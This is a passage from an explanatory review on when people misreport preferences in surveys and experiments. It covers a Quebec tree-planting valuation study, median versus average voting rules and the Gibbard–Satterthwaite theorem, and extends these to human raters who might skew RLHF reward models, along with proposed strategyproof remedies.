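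The method also affects how much each person counts in a group decision. If a researcher averaged the two payments of $10 and $100, the richer person would account for ten elevenths of the total. Zilberstein and colleagues avoid this by scaling each respondent's weights to add up to 1 before averaging them. But this scaling also makes a respondent who barely cares about heart transplants count as much as one who cares deeply.

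## Respondents who want to influence what is done with their answers

A laboratory subject who answers untruthfully does so to get a larger payment, which usually doesn't depend on anyone else's answers. A resident who answers a government survey about tree planting, or a person who rates a chatbot's replies for the company that trains it, may care more about what the government or company does next. They might answer untruthfully to get a policy or chatbot they prefer. How far they succeed also depends on everyone else's answers.

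A resident who exaggerates in an opinion survey also has less to lose than the subject who lied in the halving search from $1 to $7. By turning down $4, that subject gave up a dollar whenever the question counted. The resident loses nothing unless her exaggeration pushes the result past the point she wants.

### When a survey may change policy

Economists use surveys to estimate what people would pay for public goods, such as clean rivers, that nobody can buy individually. In one common format, respondents cast a series of yes-or-no votes, each on a project with a stated cost to them. *Truth in Consequentiality* (Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau, 2012) sets out conditions under which a respondent does best by voting truthfully. With a single project, the respondent must care about the outcome, and the authorities must be able to make her pay if the project goes ahead. A yes vote must also sometimes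 raise the project's chances and never lower them. A survey is called "consequential" if respondents care about its outcome and expect the survey to have some influence.

A series of votes needs further conditions. At most one project can go ahead, each project must match a policy that the authorities might adopt, and a vote on one project must not affect the chances of another. Switching her vote on project k then changes her expected utility by

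(change in the chance of project k) × (U_k - U_0),

where U_k is her utility if the project goes ahead and U_0 her utility if nothing does. If she wants the project, a no vote can only lower its chance, so she can't gain by lying.

The condition that votes must not affect other projects fails easily. Suppose the government will plant whichever row of trees gets the most votes. A resident who would welcome a short row but prefers a long one should vote against the short row, because it competes with the long one.

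Adaptive questions also violate the condition, and Vossler and colleagues assume that respondents see all the projects in advance. Suppose a survey asks residents to vote on planting a row of trees at a cost of $50, then at $75 after a yes or $25 after a no. The government draws one of the two questions, and each yes vote raises the chance of planting at that cost by one percentage point. A resident who values the trees at $60 gains 5 cents on average by answering truthfully, since she benefits only if the $50 question is drawn. If she says no to $50 and then yes to $25, she gains 17.5 cents on average. Drawing from a fixed list of all three costs removes her reason to lie, because she then gains 15 cents by answering truthfully and only about 12 by rejecting $50.

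### An experiment with real trees

In an experiment with 220 people in Quebec City, Vossler and colleagues tested how much these conditions matter. Each person voted on 12 plantings on farmland. The plantings differed in length, number of rows, location and cost to the voter, which ranged from 10 to 75 Canadian dollars (C$). Everyone knew that policymakers would see the results. The four groups differed in what other effects their votes could have.

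- In the first group, the organisers drew one of the 12 projects at random and carried it out with a probability equal to its share of yes votes. If it went ahead, everyone paid.
- In the second group, each yes vote added a poker chip in that project's colour to a bag, each no vote added a black chip, and one draw decided. Every project had the same chance as under the first rule, but participants may have found it harder to see that their votes were independent.
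- The third group knew that its votes could lead to a planting and a payment, but not how.
- The fourth group answered an ordinary survey, with no planting or payment.

The three groups that might have to pay gave statistically indistinguishable valuations, even though one of them did not know the rule, while the survey group gave higher ones. For a 600-metre roadside planting with three rows of trees, the survey group's average value was C$59.63, 32 percent higher than the first group's C$45.05.

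After voting, participants said how much they expected the authorities to take their choices into account. In the survey group, 25 of the 55 expected their choices to have a weak influence at most. When Vossler and colleagues excluded these 25, the survey group no longer differed significantly from any of the paying groups. Those who doubted that their answers mattered had overstated the value of the trees, while the others answered much as if they had to pay.

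That is encouraging for surveys, but 30 people are too few to show that the valuations were equal. The experimenters also did not assign the beliefs at random, so people who trust the authorities may value trees differently for other reasons. A statistical check found no sign of this, but such checks can easily miss a real difference in a small group.

Few participants seem to have voted strategically. Only one person in the survey group reported taking other people's likely votes into account, compared with a quarter of those who faced an unknown rule and about one in eight in the other two groups. Vossler and colleagues suspect that people could not see how lying would benefit them. They warn that respondents with entrenched views on a controversial subject may behave differently.

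### Why an average rewards exaggeration

When people disagree and know whether to overstate or understate their answers, the rule that combines those answers affects whether they have a reason to do so. Suppose a district has 100 kilometres of road, and three residents each say how many kilometres should have trees. Ann wants 20, Ben 30 and Carla 70, and each prefers a result closer to their own figure. If the government plants the average, truthful answers give 40 kilometres. Carla can raise this to 50 by saying 100.

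| | Ann's answer | Ben's answer | Carla's answer | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is truthful | 20 | 30 | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| Only Carla exaggerates | 20 | 30 | 100 | 50 | 30 |
| Everyone responds to the average rule | 0 | 0 | 100 | 33 | 0 |

In the last row, none of the three can get a better average by changing only their own answer. The government has learned almost nothing about what Ann and Ben want.

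If the government instead announces that it will plant the median, the middle answer, nobody has a reason to lie. Carla can say 70 or 100, and the median stays at 30. She can change it only by answering less than 30, which moves the result further from what she wants. The same holds for Ann in the other direction, and Ben already gets what he asked for.

Using the median limits how much an exaggerated answer can change the decision, but Carla still loses nothing by saying 100, so an economist could not rely on her answer to measure what she wants. The median also does not reflect how strongly people feel, since it would stay at 30 whether Carla's true figure were 35 or 100.

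In a large survey, each person has less influence. Among 1,000 respondents, one person who says 100 kilometres instead of 70 moves the average by only 30 metres. But even a tiny gain may tempt people to exaggerate if lying carries no penalty. If a third of them exaggerate by as much, the average moves by 10 kilometres, as it does in the group of three.

The median works here because each person has one ideal result and prefers results closer to it. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that no such remedy exists in general. Suppose people may rank the possible outcomes in any order, and the rule uses no random draw. If nobody can ever gain by lying, then either the rule can produce at most two outcomes, or the same person always gets her favourite among them.

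Random draws can avoid this problem, as in the first Quebec group, where each vote was only a choice between one project and no planting. The drawback is that unpopular projects sometimes win. If the organisers draw a planting that 10 percent of people want, it goes ahead one time in ten.

### Raters who want to steer a language model

Companies that train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback face a similar problem. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes the usual process, in which people rank several of the model's replies to the same request and the developer combines their rankings to train a reward model, a program that scores replies. The developer then adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring replies.

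Many raters contribute to a single set of scores, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed that the standard method in effect combines their preferences by the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each reply points according to its place in each ranking. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that raters who understand this can have a reason to misreport their preferences.

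Suppose three raters rank replies A, B, C and D, and first to last place earn 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. One rater ranks them A, B, C, D, and the other two rank them B, A, C, D. B beats A by 8 points to 7. If the first rater moves B to last place, B drops to 6 points and A wins, although two of the three raters prefer B to A.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study what a developer can do about raters who might lie to influence a model, without paying them. In their model, each of k raters compares n pairs of replies. A rater's utility from a reply is a weighted sum of its features, such as accuracy or friendliness, and she makes mistakes according to the logit rule. She cares about how the trained model behaves, and can lie by answering as if her weights were different. The developer wants the behaviour with the highest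 average utility across raters. A training method is "strategyproof" if no rater can gain by lying, whatever the others answer.

They show that two existing methods are not strategyproof. One of their examples has two raters and two possible styles, which are scored on two features we can call accuracy and friendliness. Style A scores 0.5 on both, while style B scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on friendliness. The first rater cares only about accuracy and the second only about friendliness.

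| | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|
| First rater's true utility | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Second rater's true utility | 0.50 | 0 |
| Total if both are truthful | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| First rater's utility if she pretends to dislike friendliness | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total if she pretends | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The developer picks the style with the higher total. If the first rater pretends to dislike friendliness, the developer picks style B, and the raters' true total falls from 1 to 0.75. In the worst case, one strategic rater can eliminate almost all of the group's benefit by exaggerating a feature that neither she nor any other rater cares about.

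These results show what raters could do, but not whether they do it. Carelessness may distort the scores as much as deliberate attempts to influence the outcome. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that excluding highly inconsistent raters moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

### What truthfulness costs

Some methods guarantee that no rater ever gains by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k raters, for every such method there are cases in which it achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average utility, however many comparisons each rater answers.

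The proof turns the training problem into a vote and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. The method must then either follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed options. Following one rater can greatly lower average utility. Suppose each of ten raters has a favorite style that is worth 1 to her and nothing to the others, and a common style is worth 0.99 to everyone. The method picks the favorite style of the rater it follows, so the average utility is 0.1 instead of 0.99. Choosing between two fixed styles is no better, because both may be worthless to everyone.

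Such cases may be rare, but a developer who wants a guarantee without this loss must assume something about the raters or the possible behaviours. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the developer can set each feature of the model's behaviour independently, within fixed limits. If the developer knew everyone's weights, it could then remove the reason to lie by taking the median weight on each feature and turning the feature up if the median is positive and down if it is negative. With an odd number of raters, this amounts to a separate majority vote on each feature. A rater who wants more friendliness can't get more of it by exaggerating how much she wants it.

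In practice, the developer has to estimate the weights from noisy comparisons, and errors can change the median. The proposed algorithm therefore works cautiously.

1. It estimates each rater's weights separately and puts a margin of error around them.
2. It considers every set of median weights that is possible within these margins.
3. It scores each way the model could behave by the possible median weights that are least favourable to it, and picks the behaviour with the highest score.

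A rater can then gain by lying at most an amount of the order of

κ√(d/n),

where d is the number of features and κ is larger when her comparisons cover some possible behaviours poorly. Halving this bound takes four times as many comparisons. The guarantee is approximate, like Echenique and Prasad's, and it too covers only lies that imitate some other possible respondent.

The loss in average utility is at most of the order of √(d/k) + κ*k√(d/n), where κ* measures the coverage of the best behaviour only. Increasing the number of raters, k, shrinks the first term but enlarges the second. With ten times as many raters, each would have to answer about 100 times as many comparisons to keep the second term from growing. The bound may be too pessimistic, but it provides little assurance for a developer with thousands of raters who answer a few questions each.

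The remedy also depends on two assumptions. The first is that the features are independent, which fails in the example of accuracy and friendliness because the developer could get more of one only by giving up some of the other. The second is that the median weight approaches the average as raters join, since otherwise the first part of the loss does not shrink. If 60 percent of raters give friendliness a weight of 0.1 and the rest give it -0.9, the median is 0.1 and the average is -0.3, no matter how many raters there are. The median rule then makes the model friendlier, although this lowers average utility.

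### Does any of this work choose questions adaptively?

Kleine Buening and colleagues fix every rater's comparisons in advance, so their guarantees do not cover adaptive questions. Their formula suggests that adaptive questions would let raters gain more from lying. An adaptive method would concentrate on comparisons that are informative about the best way for the model to behave, which are all a developer needs to find good behaviour. But limiting the gain from lying requires comparisons that cover every way the model could behave, because a liar might steer it anywhere. If a rater's answers determined later questions, she could also influence κ, which she cannot do when the questions are fixed.

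Hao and Duan studied a setting in which raters give feedback in sequence. According to Kleine Buening and colleagues, Hao and Duan's method gradually identifies the most accurate rater and adjusts every rater's weight to encourage honest answers. The method adapts each rater's influence rather than the choice of the next question.

Another approach is to adapt the experiment from one person to the next. In *Treatment and Welfare Learning for Policymakers*, Jee (2022) proposes this for trials that compare several aid programmes. Participants arrive in waves and rank the programmes. The researcher uses the rankings to estimate how much people value each outcome, such as income or health, and gives more places to the programmes that seem to serve those values best. Within a wave, participants choose from the remaining places in random order. If the numbers of places are fixed, nobody can gain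 by misstating their ranking.

In simulations with four programmes and 15 waves of 100 people, this design identified the best programme 95 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent when assignment was purely random. An adaptive trial that maximised a standard index of the three outcomes identified the best programme only 39 percent of the time, because it did not take into account what participants valued.

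However, in Jee's algorithm the rankings in each wave also help set the number of places in that wave. A participant might therefore exaggerate her preferences to create more places in the programme she wants. Setting the number of places using only rankings from earlier waves would remove this incentive for someone who cares only about her own place, but not for someone who wants to influence what later participants get or which programme the government eventually adopts.

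### Are choices enough?

Even if everyone answers truthfully, their choices may not contain what a developer needs to know. Gans and Holden (2026) raise this question in the title of their paper, *Are Revealed Preferences All You Need for AI Alignment?* Economists infer revealed preferences from people's choices. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) argues that training on human feedback relies on the same idea. It lists three assumptions that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had identified behind this idea: preferences represent human values adequately, rationality means satisfying preferences as far as possible, and fitting AI systems to preference data makes them safe.

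Preference data usually come from many people who each say which of two options they prefer. Nadis (2026), in *When it comes to predicting people's preferences*, reports a proof by Cherapanamjeri, Farina, Daskalakis and Mohammadpour that such comparisons cannot reveal correlations in what people like. If enough people rank three options instead, their rankings can reveal these correlations.

Suppose a chatbot can be cautious, moderate or bold. In one population, half the people rank the styles in that order and the other half in the reverse order. In a second population, all six possible orders are equally common. Every comparison of two styles splits 50-50 in both populations, so no number of pooled comparisons can distinguish them. Yet a company that offered only a cautious and a bold version would give everyone in the first population their favourite, but would disappoint the third of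 the second population who prefer moderate.

Asking people to rank all three styles would reveal the difference, and so would asking each person for all three comparisons and keeping her answers together, as economic experiments do. The median remedy also needs enough answers from each rater to estimate her weights. If users are anonymous, it may be impossible to link each person's answers.

Written descriptions can supply some of the information that single choices leave out. Cruz, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues, in *A Description is Worth a Million Clicks* (2026), compared two ways of recommending products and books on six datasets from Amazon and Goodreads. One was collaborative filtering, which predicts what a person will like from the behaviour of many users. The other gave a language model the person's past reviews and descriptions of the items, without any training for the task. Collaborative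 filtering needed roughly a million interactions to match the language model, though the number varied from 300,000 to 10 million across datasets. These interactions came from all users combined, so the result does not mean that one review is worth a million clicks by the same person. Combining both kinds of data worked better than using either alone.

Cruz and colleagues suggest that a review gives the model information about characteristics that many items share, while a click records only one choice. For example, a reader's complaint that a novel was too slow is also evidence about that reader's taste in many other novels.

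In a paid experiment, Ellis and Huang (2026), *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 subjects make 13 choices between lotteries and write instructions for an AI system that would choose for them. The system correctly predicted 74 percent of a subject's later choices from her earlier ones, and 71 percent from her instructions. Two choices were enough to predict as accurately as the instructions did. Instructions written by an AI system did about as well as the full set of choices, so the weakness was in what people managed to write, not in language itself. People probably find it easier to explain why a novel was dull than to state a general rule for choosing between gambles.

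Ellis and Huang's design also shows when a wish for influence is harmless. A subject's bonus could depend on what the AI system chose for her, so she wanted it to learn her preferences accurately, and nobody else's answers affected its choices. She had little reason to mislead it unless she expected it to misinterpret honest answers. It is unclear whether people would describe their tastes as candidly if they knew their words would shape a system they share with others who disagree.

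### Which laboratory tools carry over

Drawing the choice that counts from a fixed list works wherever someone can carry out the draw, and the prize need not be money. Kaji (2026), in *A LATE-Targeting Experimental Design for Multi-Arm RCTs*, uses places in a trial as the prize. Participants name the treatment they prefer, and the researcher makes that treatment somewhat more likely. With three treatments, for example, the named one might have a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/4 each. A participant who names another treatment shifts a probability of 1/4 from her favourite to one she likes less, so she is strictly better off telling the truth.

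Kaji also proves that no such lottery can give participants a strict reason to reveal the rest of their ranking. Participants can switch treatments after the draw, so someone who would leave either of the other two for her favourite may not care which of them she is assigned. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because subjects cannot exchange their prizes.

The random draw works poorly when one result applies to everyone. A government can plant a randomly drawn row of trees, but it is unlikely to choose a pension system that way. A company could draw one rater at random and train its model to suit her. This would give every rater a reason to be truthful, but in the example with the pet styles it would also lose nine tenths of the benefit.

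Payments can carry over in a different form. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes methods based on the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, which charges each participant for the loss her report causes the others. In the example with two styles, the first rater gains 0.25 by pretending to dislike friendliness, but she would have to pay 0.5 for the second rater's loss. The developer must express utility in money and collect the charge, which is realistic for companies that share a model but not for ordinary raters.

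The survey also mentions peer prediction, which pays people based on how their answers relate to other people's when nobody can check the truth. It can reward care and honesty, but a rater who values her influence on the model more than the payment will still lie. Developers have even fewer options when users are anonymous. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that contracts, performance tests and questions with known answers are not feasible with these users.

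A complex method protects a laboratory experiment from strategic answers better than it protects a survey. Ray's subjects could hardly work out which lie would earn them more money, but a rater who wants a friendlier chatbot only has to favour the friendlier reply every time. An adaptive method may make her false answers more effective even if she doesn't understand how it works.

Correcting the answers afterwards is also harder when a government averages them, because a respondent's best lie depends not only on her own preferences but also on what she expects the others to say. On the price list that stops at the first accepted offer, a subject's best lie depends only on her own preferences and the announced probabilities. Ann and Ben both answered 0, although one wanted 20 kilometres of trees and the other 30, so no formula can recover that difference from their answers.

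The methods for choosing informative questions carry over most easily, since they need only a model of how people answer. They keep their advantage if respondents are truthful and the model fits, but the studies of moral preferences show that this is far from certain. A developer who suspects strategic answers could use adaptive questions to learn about each person, but base the shared decision on a separate set of fixed questions. This loses some of the time that adaptive questioning saves, but it prevents a respondent from influencing which questions are used for the shared decision. She can still exaggerate her answers to them, so the developer would also need a rule, such as the median, under which she gains nothing by exaggerating.
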